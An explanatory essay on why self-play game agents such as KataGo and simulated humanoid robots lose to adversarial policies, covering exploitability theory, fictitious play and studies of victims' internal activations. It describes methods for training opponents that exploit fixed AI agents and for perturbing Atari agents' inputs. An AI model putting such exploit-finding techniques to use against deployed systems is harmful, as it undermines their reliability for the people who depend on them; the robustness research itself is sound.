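# How self-play game agents represent adversarial opponents, and what this shows about their robustness

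## Self-play agents, their opponents and their internal activations

Self-play trains a game-playing agent on games against itself or its earlier versions. It has produced programs that beat the best humans at Go, and simulated robots that learned to run, tackle and block without anyone programming those skills. Yet some of these agents lose to opponents that play badly by ordinary standards but were trained specifically to beat them. Researchers have looked for the reason partly inside the agents' neural networks, by comparing the numbers a network computes when the agent faces a normal opponent with those it computes when the agent faces one trained to exploit it.

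In the game *You Shall Not Pass*, two simulated humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line behind the blocker, and the blocker wins if it does not. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) matched a runner trained by self-play against two blockers. A competent blocker from the same self-play training stopped the runner in 47% of games. A blocker trained only to beat this runner stopped it in 86%, though it never stands up. It collapses into a contorted heap, and the runner falls over without any contact.

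The runner here is the victim, the trained agent under attack. Its weights (the adjustable numbers in its network) stay fixed while its opponent learns. The collapsing blocker is an adversarial policy, or adversary, which is an opponent trained to beat one particular victim using only legal moves. It needed 20 million timesteps of training, compared with at least 680 million for the victim.

The rewards used in the original training may matter. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), who built the game and described it in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, gave a blocker +1000 for stopping the runner and finishing on its feet, but 0 for stopping it and finishing on the ground. Blockers in self-play therefore had much less to gain from lying down, and the runner probably faced few skilled opponents on the ground. Gleave and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their adversary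 for any win.

### Policies, values and search

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A policy network is a neural network that does this. The robots' networks take in the positions, velocities and contact forces of the agent's own joints, plus the positions of the opponent's joints, and their outputs move the body. A value estimate predicts how well the game will turn out from the current position. The robots' value estimates guide training and aren't used during play.

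In self-play, an agent can train against the latest version of its opponent or an older one. Bansal and colleagues found that when agents trained against the latest version, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, so they used randomly chosen older versions instead.

Board-game programs add search. The standard recipe is that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced. One network with weights θ takes a position *s* and returns two things:

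(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here **p** holds a probability for each move, and v forecasts the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). The program then grows a tree of possible continuations. Each step of growth, a playout, starts at the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, which it adds and evaluates with the network. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule by which KataGo, an open-source Go program on the same pattern, picks the next move *c* on the way down. It takes the move with the highest

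V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value found so far beneath that move, P(c) is the network's probability for it, N(c) counts the playouts already sent through it, and N is the total over all the alternatives.

Suppose the search has run 100 playouts, 80 through move A (value 0.60, probability 0.5) and 20 through move B (value 0.55, probability 0.3). Adding each move's bonus to its value gives 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67 for A and 0.55 + 0.16 = 0.71 for B, so the next playout tries B, although A has the higher value so far. A move with probability 0.001 and no playouts gets a bonus of only 0.011. Search can leave such a move unexamined for a long time, which is one way a network's mistake can go uncorrected even after a lot of search.

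When the search stops, the program chooses among moves according to how many playouts each received. Training closes the loop. After a self-play game with result z, Silver and colleagues adjust the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate toward the game's actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities toward the search's distribution π, and the third keeps the weights small. The network learns to imitate the search, and later searches then use the improved network. Training uses no human games. But the network gets feedback only on positions reached in the program's own play, which includes some random noise to encourage exploration.

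A Go victim's strength depends on its visits, the number of positions its search examines before each move. With no search, KataGo plays straight from its policy output. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that the strongest KataGo network of the time played at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and well above the best humans at 4,096 visits. KataGo is still stronger than human players. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin had chosen the handicap because he thought humans had no chance in an even game.

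### The rules of Go

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. Filling a group's last liberty captures it and removes it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, that the opponent cannot fill at once. KataGo's rules use a stricter term, pass-alive, for a group that survives even if its owner passes every turn. The game ends after two passes in a row. Under the rules in John Tromp's *The game of Go*, each player then counts their own stones plus the empty points that only their stones border. Human players usually agree which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. In KataGo's games against adversaries, doomed stones were removed only inside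 pass-alive areas, so those elsewhere still counted. A cyclic group is one whose stones form a large loop, and like any other group it needs eyes or spare liberties to survive.

### A fixed victim is part of the environment

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. In general each player faces a moving target, since the best move depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent may adapt. Write T(s, a, b) for the probabilities of the next state when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b in state s. If the victim's policy π is fixed, its action is just one more random draw, and the adversary faces

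T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(·|s)

Because the victim is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the rules of a one-player problem. Gleave and colleagues could therefore train the attacker with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy through trial, error and reward. They argue that a fixed victim is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

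To beat a fixed victim, an adversary needs to know that victim's habits but doesn't need general skill at the game. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent that always plays paper wins half its games and loses a quarter, an average gain of 0.25 per game. That opponent is still a poor player, because it loses every game to anyone who always plays scissors.

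Such a win is meaningful because, in a zero-sum game, the adversary can lower the victim's score only by raising its own. In a cooperative game, the adversary can ruin the victim's score by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) ran this attack in a coin-collecting game. The adversary collected no coins, and every victim scored zero, however good its policy was.

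### Attacks within the rules and attacks on the input

Earlier attacks on game-playing networks tampered with their inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the screen images shown to agents playing Atari games. Their basic method shifts every pixel by a tiny amount, in whichever direction most increases the network's error. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.001 often cut the agent's score by half or more. In Pong, a variant that changes a few pixels heavily added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real one.

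An adversarial policy cannot alter the victim's observations directly. As Gleave and colleagues point out, a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. The collapsing blocker affects the runner's input only through the position of its own body. The attack in *When Actions Disappear* (2026) goes outside the rules, as direct changes to observations do, by removing some of the victim's available actions. Self-play agents proved brittle under this attack too, but a loss after an agent's best moves have been removed is weaker evidence of a flaw in how it plays.

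Experiments also differ in how much of the victim the attacker can see. Gleave and colleagues allowed only black-box access, in which the adversary plays against the victim and observes its actions. Wang and colleagues allowed gray-box access, in which the attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, but cannot see the weights. Their adversary does this during its own search to predict the victim's replies. White-box access includes the inside of the network, though researchers define it somewhat differently. Huang and colleagues use the term for access to the architecture and weights. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, use it for an adversary that reads the victim's action probabilities, value estimate or internal activations at every step of play.

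### What activations are

Activations are the numbers that a network's internal units produce for a given input. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes on the result, often after replacing negative values with zero. Imagine a runner whose network has two inputs, the height *h* of the blocker's torso and the spread *s* of its limbs, and two internal units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 2h − s)
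- unit 2 = max(0, 2s − h)

The output is unit 1 − 0.5 × unit 2 − 0.2. The runner keeps going if this is positive and swerves if it is negative.

| Blocker | h | s | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.3 | keep going |
| Slightly crouched | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.2 | keep going |
| Upright, limbs wide | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | keep going |
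| On the ground | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 | −1.05 | swerve |

If we take the first two rows as the reference set for normal play, the activations in the last two are off-distribution, meaning unlike those in that set. Only the blocker on the ground changes the runner's action.

Real networks have many more units. For the robots, Gleave and colleagues recorded two layers of 64 units, or 128 numbers per timestep. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues mainly attacked is convolutional, so its layers consist of parallel feature maps, or channels, with one value per board point. With 256 channels on a 19×19 board, one layer yields 92,416 numbers. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, KataGo has since added transformer networks, which have a different design. Findings about particular channels therefore may not carry over to its newest versions.

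### Three separate questions

Three questions need separate answers: whether a victim's activations differ when it faces an adversary, whether that difference causes the loss, and whether self-play is responsible.

Once someone has chosen a reference set, they can measure whether an agent's activations differ from it. The robots' activations do differ when they face adversarial opponents. But an opponent that moved at random also produced unusual activations in the runner, and that opponent won less than 1% of its games, so unusual activations are evidently not enough to make a victim lose.

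To show that a unit causes a decision, a researcher has to intervene on the network. One method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. In the toy network, copying unit 2's value of 0 from the upright run into the run with the blocker on the ground raises the output only to −0.2, and the runner still swerves. Copying unit 1's value of 1.5 instead raises the output to 0.45, and the runner keeps going. Restoring unit 1 therefore corrects the decision, although a map of the largest differences would have pointed to unit 2, which changed by 1.7 compared with 1.5 for unit 1.

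Showing that self-play causes these weaknesses requires a comparison with agents trained some other way, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Huang and colleagues' Atari agents were fragile without any self-play. Casper and colleagues trained their simulated football victims first against a rule-based bot and then against another agent from that first phase, and adversaries found weaknesses in those victims too. However, self-play does determine which opponents a victim meets, and the runner's training partners had little incentive to compete while lying on the ground. The collapsing blocker could not have won as it did if self-play always ended in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so it matters what the method guarantees and under which conditions.

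## What theory says self-play can guarantee

Game theory gives an exact meaning to a policy that no opponent can exploit. Write v(π, σ) for the average result of a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses σ. In a two-player zero-sum game, π\* and σ\* form a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing only their own policy:

v(π, σ\*) ≤ v(π\*, σ\*) ≤ v(π\*, σ) for every π and σ

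The middle term is the value of the game, v\*. By the right-hand inequality, a player who uses π\* gets at least v\* on average, whoever the opponent is. The exploitability of a policy is how far it falls short of v\* against the opponent that is best against it, its best response:

exploitability(π) = v\* − min over σ of v(π, σ)

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, then v\* = 0. Suppose a policy plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, gaining 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game on average. An opponent who always plays rock would lose 0.1 per game, and one who always plays scissors would lose 0.2. Paper is therefore the best response, and the policy's exploitability is 0.3. A policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

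Equilibrium play limits how much a player can lose, but it may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. The one-third policy only ties on average with someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every game. Match results can therefore understate how exploitable a player is. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck. The agent was slightly more exploitable than one that acted at random. Yet against a near-equilibrium opponent, it lost only 30% as much as it would have lost to a best response.

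### Beating the latest opponent, or all of them on average

Suppose each new version of an agent learns only to beat the version before it. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version always plays rock, the second will always play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, but the fourth is no better than the first. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the problem to self-play's assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier versions. Smaller learning steps don't stop the cycling. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) explains that two players who each improve by small gradient steps circle around the equilibrium without settling on it, although their strategies averaged over time do converge.

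Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, uses that average. In each round, both players choose a best response to the mixture of moves their opponent has played so far. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, they then play paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in ever longer runs. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives formulas for the running counts, from which the exploitability follows:

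| Rounds | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 / 3 / 5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 900 | 280 / 300 / 320 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 / 30,000 / 30,200 | 0.0022 | 1 |

The average gets steadily safer, while the latest policy is always a single fixed move that an opponent can beat every time.

In this game, cutting the average strategy's exploitability to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Wang's paper disproved this with a ten-action game in which the same improvement takes a thousand times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that the rate can be arbitrarily slow. In one of their games, with 76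 actions per player, the same improvement takes 100 million times as many rounds. They built these games to be hard, and fictitious play converges faster in many others. Still, Robinson's theorem alone guarantees very little for any realistic amount of training.

### What the guarantee asks of a neural network

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, adapted fictitious play to games with many moves in sequence. They relied on a more tolerant version of the theorem, which allows some error at every step:

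Π′ = (1 − α) Π + α (B + M)

Here Π is a player's average policy and Π′ is the updated one. B is the new response to the opponent's average policy, M is any error made in updating the average, and α is the weight of the newest response. Brown's original version has α = 1/t in round t and no errors. The average still converges if B's shortfall from a true best response, the cumulative effect of the errors M, and α all shrink to zero, with α shrinking slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite.

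So best responses can be approximate, as long as their error converges to zero. Deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee this. Training stops after a finite budget with a policy of unknown quality, and measuring how far that policy falls short of an exact best response in a large game would require the exact best response that training failed to find.

Another difficulty is that learning from sampled games can leave some situations unvisited. One of Heinrich and colleagues' two algorithms avoids this by recomputing its policy at every state of the game in every round. The other, Fictitious Self-Play, learns from sampled games, and their result on learning the average policy this way assumes that opponents play every action with some probability, so that any situation can come up. In practice, they recommend sampling against the opponent's current average policy, which concentrates learning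 on likely situations. In one version of a poker endgame with about 10 million states, the sampling algorithm reached an exploitability of 0.11 within 30 seconds, while the exhaustive one was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so a network must generalize to nearly all of them from the few it has trained on.

Self-play systems also tend to drop the averaging. Savcı points out that deep reinforcement learning normally keeps only the last network. Training against older versions, as Bansal and colleagues did, brings the opponents closer to an average over the past, but the runner that plays is still one snapshot, and the theorem covers only the average of all the runners. Averaging the networks' weights would not fix this, because the resulting network does not generally play like the average of their policies. Heinrich and colleagues instead train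 a separate model to imitate the agent's past behaviour, but they left open whether a finite amount of computation per round can guarantee convergence. Other methods pull the newest policy toward a reference policy so that it stops cycling through strategies.

### Local equilibria and neglected positions

Gradient training changes a network's weights a little at a time, so it can stop at a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change to their own policy but one would gain from a large change. This may have happened in *You Shall Not Pass*. A standing blocker that crouched slightly would probably block worse, and training would undo the change, even though a blocker lying in a heap beats this runner. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even against victims in a local equilibrium, because they started each adversary from random weights, and training from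 there would probably not lead back to familiar play.

Their result does rule out a true Nash equilibrium between the runner and its training partner. Changing only the blocker nearly doubled the blocker's win rate, and in an equilibrium neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

An equilibrium policy must also cope with moves that a sensible opponent would never try, but self-play provides little practice against them. A kind of position that makes up a millionth of the training data gets a millionth of the weight in the training loss, however badly the network misjudges it. Because both sides use the same network, the side that would profit from such a position also misjudges it and steers away, so the games that would correct the error rarely happen.

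The usual starting point makes this worse. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that every standard self-play game begins from the empty board. According to work by Trudeau and Bowling, described in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), this can leave important later positions with too little training. One remedy, Go-Exploit, starts some games from stored positions instead. But those positions come from the program's own games and searches, so they may still miss the ones an adversary would lead it to.

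Timbers and colleagues found a clear case of a neglected position in Go. They trained their own AlphaZero agent and then an adversary against it. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, and the adversary won because the scoring did not remove doomed stones. The agent had predicted its own win until the end. Their best guess is that the agent had seen such boards only at the very start of its self-play training, and that later training had erased what it learned from them.

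Search did not stop the agent from passing. The network rated the position after a pass as a certain win but gave passing a very low probability, so the search barely explored it until late in the game. In one instance, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by then passing had received so many search visits that the agent chose it anyway.

### When strength is not a single scale

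Games in which self-play goes in circles are non-transitive: A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a part that behaves like a rating and a part that is purely cyclic. If φ(a, b) is positive when agent a beats agent b, then

φ(a, b) = f(a) − f(b) + c(a, b)

where f is a rating and c is the cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole set of agents. The split depends on which agents the set contains and how much weight each has.

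Their disc game is a purely cyclic example. Each agent is a point in a disc, and φ(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. The agent at (1, 0) loses to (0, −1), which loses to (−1, 0), which loses to (0, 1), which loses to (1, 0). An agent that trains only against its latest version can travel round the disc forever, and the point at the centre ties with every agent.

In a mixed game, an adversary rated below its victim wins only if c(adversary, victim) exceeds the gap in their ratings. So when a poor player beats a superhuman one, the cyclic part must be large for that pair, even if ratings predict nearly all other games well.

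Self-play seldom includes such poor players because training against equals is more efficient. Under the Elo rating model, common in chess and Go, the chance of winning depends on the rating gap along an S-shaped curve that is steepest between equals. Against an opponent that an agent already beats 99.9% of the time, a small gain in rating changes the chance of winning about 250 times less than it does against an equal. But training against equals leaves out opponents that are weak in general yet dangerous to one particular agent.

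#### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that non-transitivity should matter less as players improve. It describes a game's strategies as forming a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow near perfect play. If so, self-play might cycle between strategies early in training, but agents as strong as KataGo should be nearly free of this problem.

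The proof in "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" concerns the wide middle of the skill range. Two strategies can use their first moves as a code to identify themselves, then play out whatever result their designer has assigned to that pairing. The designer can therefore build a cycle, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first, of any length up to the number of available codes. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits of such signalling, so it has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But these strategies are contrived and weak, and no one trying to win would play them.

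The narrowing toward the tip is a hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues tested it on samples of about 1,000 agents for most games, using only a 3×3 board for Go, and found that cycles were most extensive among agents of middling strength. *JiangJun* (2023) later reported the same shape for Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

Samples like these can miss the cycles that matter here. The 3×3 Go agents were ordinary search programs with different settings, and nobody had trained them to exploit a strong player. Balduzzi and colleagues warned that an agent which looks simply inferior may belong to a cycle that no one has fully observed, just as rock looks inferior to paper if you have never seen scissors.

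Wang and colleagues found such a cycle on the full board. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. In the strictest version of the spinning-top model, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. The amateurs, the adversary and KataGo would therefore share a layer, which puts KataGo in the wide part of the spinning top. The model can still be correct if its narrow tip contains only near-perfect play, but then beating every human doesn't show that a program has reached the tip.

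### Why Go needs no randomness

In rock-paper-scissors a player must randomise, because every fixed move loses to another. A Go player doesn't need to, because players take turns and both see the whole board, which makes Go a game of perfect information. In principle, one can solve such a game by working backward from finished positions. Leaving draws aside, a position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and otherwise it is lost. Repeating this for every position gives a best move in each. A player who always makes that move gets at least the value of the game, even against an opponent who knows every choice in advance.

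The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, but may oscillate when players have hidden information. That result describes an idealised learner. A real network cannot store a correct value for every position and encounters hardly any of them in training.

A deterministic Go program could in principle play perfectly, so predictability alone doesn't explain why a superhuman one loses to an adversary. If it loses from a position it could have won, its network and search together produced at least one wrong move, so its exploitability reflects approximation error. In the robot games, by contrast, both players act at the same moment, so good play may require some unpredictability, and even a well-trained policy might lose because it is too predictable.

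Perfect information also makes exploitability a coarse measure. A winning sequence of moves works every time against a program that always makes the same move in the same position. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line is therefore as exploitable as one that always resigns. KataGo almost certainly has losing lines too, since perfect Go is out of reach. Programs differ in how hard these lines are to find, which Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring by how much training an adversary needs.

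### What a trained adversary can prove

No one can compute an exact best response to a Go program, so researchers train an adversary and see how well it does. Whatever the adversary a achieves, the best response does at least as well:

exploitability(π) ≥ v\* − v(π, a)

A trained adversary therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. In *You Shall Not Pass* the value of the game is unknown, but it cancels out when we add the runner's exploitability to that of its original blocker. The adversary wins 86% of games against the runner and the original blocker wins 47%, so if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the sum is at least 0.86 − 0.47 = 0.39. The win rates alone don't determine how much of that total is the runner's.

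The accuracy of the bound depends on the attacker. Timbers and colleagues tested learned adversaries in cases where they could compute the maximum possible gain exactly. The adversaries achieved 93% of that gain against the trained Leduc poker agent, but only 69% against a player who always calls in a form of Texas Hold'em. A simple method designed for poker achieved 99% against the same player.

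In chess, their attack succeeded against an AlphaZero agent early in its training but failed against all later versions. Those versions were still far from perfect, since even the final agent, using search, could beat the chess program Stockfish only up to level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attack failed because the adversary never won a game and so had no successes to learn from.

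## Simulated robots: activations against normal and adversarial opponents

A trained adversary can show that a victim is exploitable without showing why it loses. Gleave and colleagues looked for the reason inside their victims' networks, in the first study to compare a self-play agent's activations against normal and adversarial opponents. They used four games that Bansal and colleagues had built in a physics simulator:

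- *You Shall Not Pass*, with the runner as the victim.
- *Kick and Defend*, a penalty shootout. The victim is the kicker, and the goalie wins if the ball stays out of the goal and the goalie stays close to it.
- *Sumo Humans*, in which two humanoids in a round arena each try to stay standing until the other has fallen.
- *Sumo Ants*, the same contest between four-legged robots.

Bansal and colleagues had trained the eleven victims for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps and released their weights. The victims were one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim, from different random starting points, and kept the best. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Adversaries received a negative reward for ties as well as losses. For comparison,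 the victims also played normal opponents from the same self-play training, an opponent that moved at random, and an inactive one that exerted no force at its joints.

### Win rates and reruns

The table gives the share of games that each kind of opponent won. The figures for normal opponents and adversaries are for the median victim in each game.

| Game | Normal opponent | Adversary | Random or inactive opponent |
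|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

In *Sumo Ants* the adversaries did poorly.

The adversarial goalie, like the adversarial blocker, never stands up, although the original rewards discouraged this for both. Bansal and colleagues gave a goalie 1,000 points for keeping the ball out, 500 more if it had touched the ball, and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. The kickers often failed to score even when the goalie did nothing.

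In *Sumo Humans*, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary can't lie down. It kneels in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against the other two the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than normal opponents did. In the original game, a wrestler that fell before its opponent had touched it got a tie, but Gleave and colleagues changed the rule so that it lost. The victims had trained under the original rule, so they had less reason to avoid such falls. When Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) reran the attack in *Imitating Opponent to Win* and counted ties separately, the adversary won 22% of games and tied 39%.

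The 86% win rate in *You Shall Not Pass* comes from the best of five adversaries, and reruns have produced lower rates. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack from eight random starting points and averaged just above 50%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, got 52%, and Bui and colleagues got 56%. The normal blocker won 38% of Bui and colleagues' games, so the adversary still had a clear advantage, but a typical run of the attack seems much weaker than the best one.

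### A model of normal activations

For the activation study, Gleave and colleagues took one victim in each game and recorded 20,000 timesteps of play against each opponent. They treated the 128 activations from each timestep as a single list, x, and fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the lists from games against one normal opponent. Such a model describes data as a set of overlapping clouds, here 20 of them:

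p(x) = w₁ N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + w₂₀ N(x; μ₂₀, C₂₀)

The weight w of a cloud is its share of the data, μ is its centre, and the covariance matrix C describes its width and tilt. N is the Gaussian density, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. For one cloud, its logarithm is

log N(x; μ, C) = −½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) − ½ log det C − 64 log 2π

The first term measures how far x lies from the centre, relative to the cloud's width in that direction. A list of activations gets a low log-likelihood if it lies far from every cloud. A given shift lowers the log-likelihood more in directions where activations hardly vary during normal play.

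This is a large model for the amount of data. Each cloud has 128 numbers for its centre and 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 for its covariance. With the 19 free weights, that makes 167,699 parameters, estimated from at most 20,000 timesteps, or about 1,000 per cloud. Consecutive timesteps are also nearly identical, because a body moves very little between them, so the data contain much less information than the same number of independent samples would. A model that fits such data too closely underestimates how much normal activations vary, which makes the activations against any new opponent look more unusual than they are.

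Some evidence suggests that this did not spoil the comparison. Gleave and colleagues tried between 5 and 80 clouds, with full covariances or simpler ones that ignore tilt. They judged the fits on held-back play and with a score that penalises extra parameters. Twenty clouds with full covariances came first for most victims and second for the rest. In most games, activations against other normal opponents scored almost as high as the held-back play, which would be surprising if the model had just memorised one opponent's games.

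Activations were least likely against the adversaries, but only slightly more likely against the random opponent. Since the random and inactive opponents hardly ever won outside *Kick and Defend*, Gleave and colleagues concluded that most victims perform well on unfamiliar observations unless those observations are optimised to harm them.

In *Sumo Humans*, the victim's activations were as unlikely against competent wrestlers that the model had not been fitted to as against an opponent moving at random. An unusual score in that game may therefore mean only that the victim is facing a different wrestler. Only one trained blocker was available for *You Shall Not Pass*, where the adversary's success is most striking, so the same check could not be made there.

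### Why unusual activations can be harmless

The likelihood depends on how much each unit varies in normal play, not on what the unit does. Suppose an "idle unit" has a standard deviation of 0.1 in normal play and no effect on the runner's movement, while a "balance unit" has a standard deviation of 1 and controls how far the runner leans. A random opponent that shifts the idle unit by 0.6 lowers the log-likelihood by ½ × (0.6 / 0.1)² = 18 but does not change how the runner moves. An adversary that shifts the balance unit by 2 lowers the log-likelihood by only ½ × (2 / 1)² = 2, but it may tip the runner over.

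In real networks, many changes to the activations don't affect the action. The humanoid, for example, has 17 joints. If the final layer of 64 units controls each joint through one weighted sum, its activations can change in at least 64 − 17 = 47 independent directions without changing the action. An adversary and a random opponent can therefore shift the activations equally far from normal but have very different effects on the robot's actions.

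Losing can also cause unusual activations. The runner's inputs include the positions of its own joints, so its activations will look unusual once it starts to fall, whatever the cause. Gleave and colleagues did not separate the moments before a fall from those after it. Comparing only the moments before the runner lost its balance would better show whether the unusual activations came before the fall. Losing can't fully explain them, because they also occurred against the random opponent, which the runner beat almost every time. In those games, the most likely reason is that the opponent's body was in positions that normal opponents rarely take, which changes the network's input directly.

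A high likelihood also doesn't prove that activations are normal. In a single cloud with 128 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical point lies about √128 ≈ 11.3 from the centre, and its log-likelihood is about 64 lower than the centre's. Activations exactly at the centre would therefore score as more normal than those from any real game, although real games practically never produce them. This matters little for the adversaries here, which scored low, but it would matter to anyone who used the model to detect abnormal activations.

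### Maps of activations

Gleave and colleagues also drew maps of the activations with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a flat page and tries to keep close neighbours together. For each pair of points it computes

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points k other than i. The result is large if xⱼ is one of the points nearest to xᵢ. The width σᵢ varies from point to point, so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours, known as the perplexity. The method then averages the scores in both directions to get a value pᵢⱼ for each pair. On the page, it measures closeness by a value qᵢⱼ proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), where y is a point's position, and it moves the points around to make Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) as small as possible.

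The maps used 5,000 timesteps against each opponent and a perplexity of 250. On one kicker's map, the points for the adversary, the random opponent and the normal opponent are clearly separate. The adversary's points are the most widely spread, followed by the random opponent's.

The separation agrees with the mixture model, but the spread is weak evidence. If every distance inside a group of points far from all the others doubles, the method doubles σᵢ for each point in the group, so every p(j|i) stays the same, and so does the map. Moving two groups further apart also doesn't change the map once the scores between them are practically zero. A t-SNE map can therefore show that groups are distinct, but not how widely each one spreads or how far apart they are. Gleave and colleagues could have tested the spread by measuring distances in the original 128 dimensions.

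They also chose a perplexity of 250 by eye, from eight values between 5 and 1,000, because it gave the clearest picture. Successive timesteps in a game have similar activations, so a single game can form its own streak or cluster.

Bui and colleagues later used similar maps to explain why their own attacks worked better. They trained adversaries with the help of a network that imitates the victim and predicts its next action. In all four games, the victim's activations against these adversaries fell in different regions of the map from those produced by earlier attacks. They argue that reaching these regions helped them find better adversaries during training. Their win rates only partly support this, since a victim whose activations reach a new region can evidently still win. In *Sumo Humans*, their adversaries won more than 70% of games, twice as many as the best earlier attack. But in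 *You Shall Not Pass*, one of their two versions won 58%, compared with 68% for Guo and colleagues' attack, and in *Sumo Ants* both won only 2–3%, while a normal opponent won 39%.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, published a map of the victim's actions, though they describe it as showing network activation. Each point represents all the actions in one game, with 250 games per opponent, which avoids treating near-identical timesteps as separate evidence. However, the map shows only that the victim behaved differently, not the computation that led to the behaviour. Gong and colleagues also take the wider area covered by their adversary's points as a sign that it found additional weaknesses, but this inference has the same problem with spread as before.

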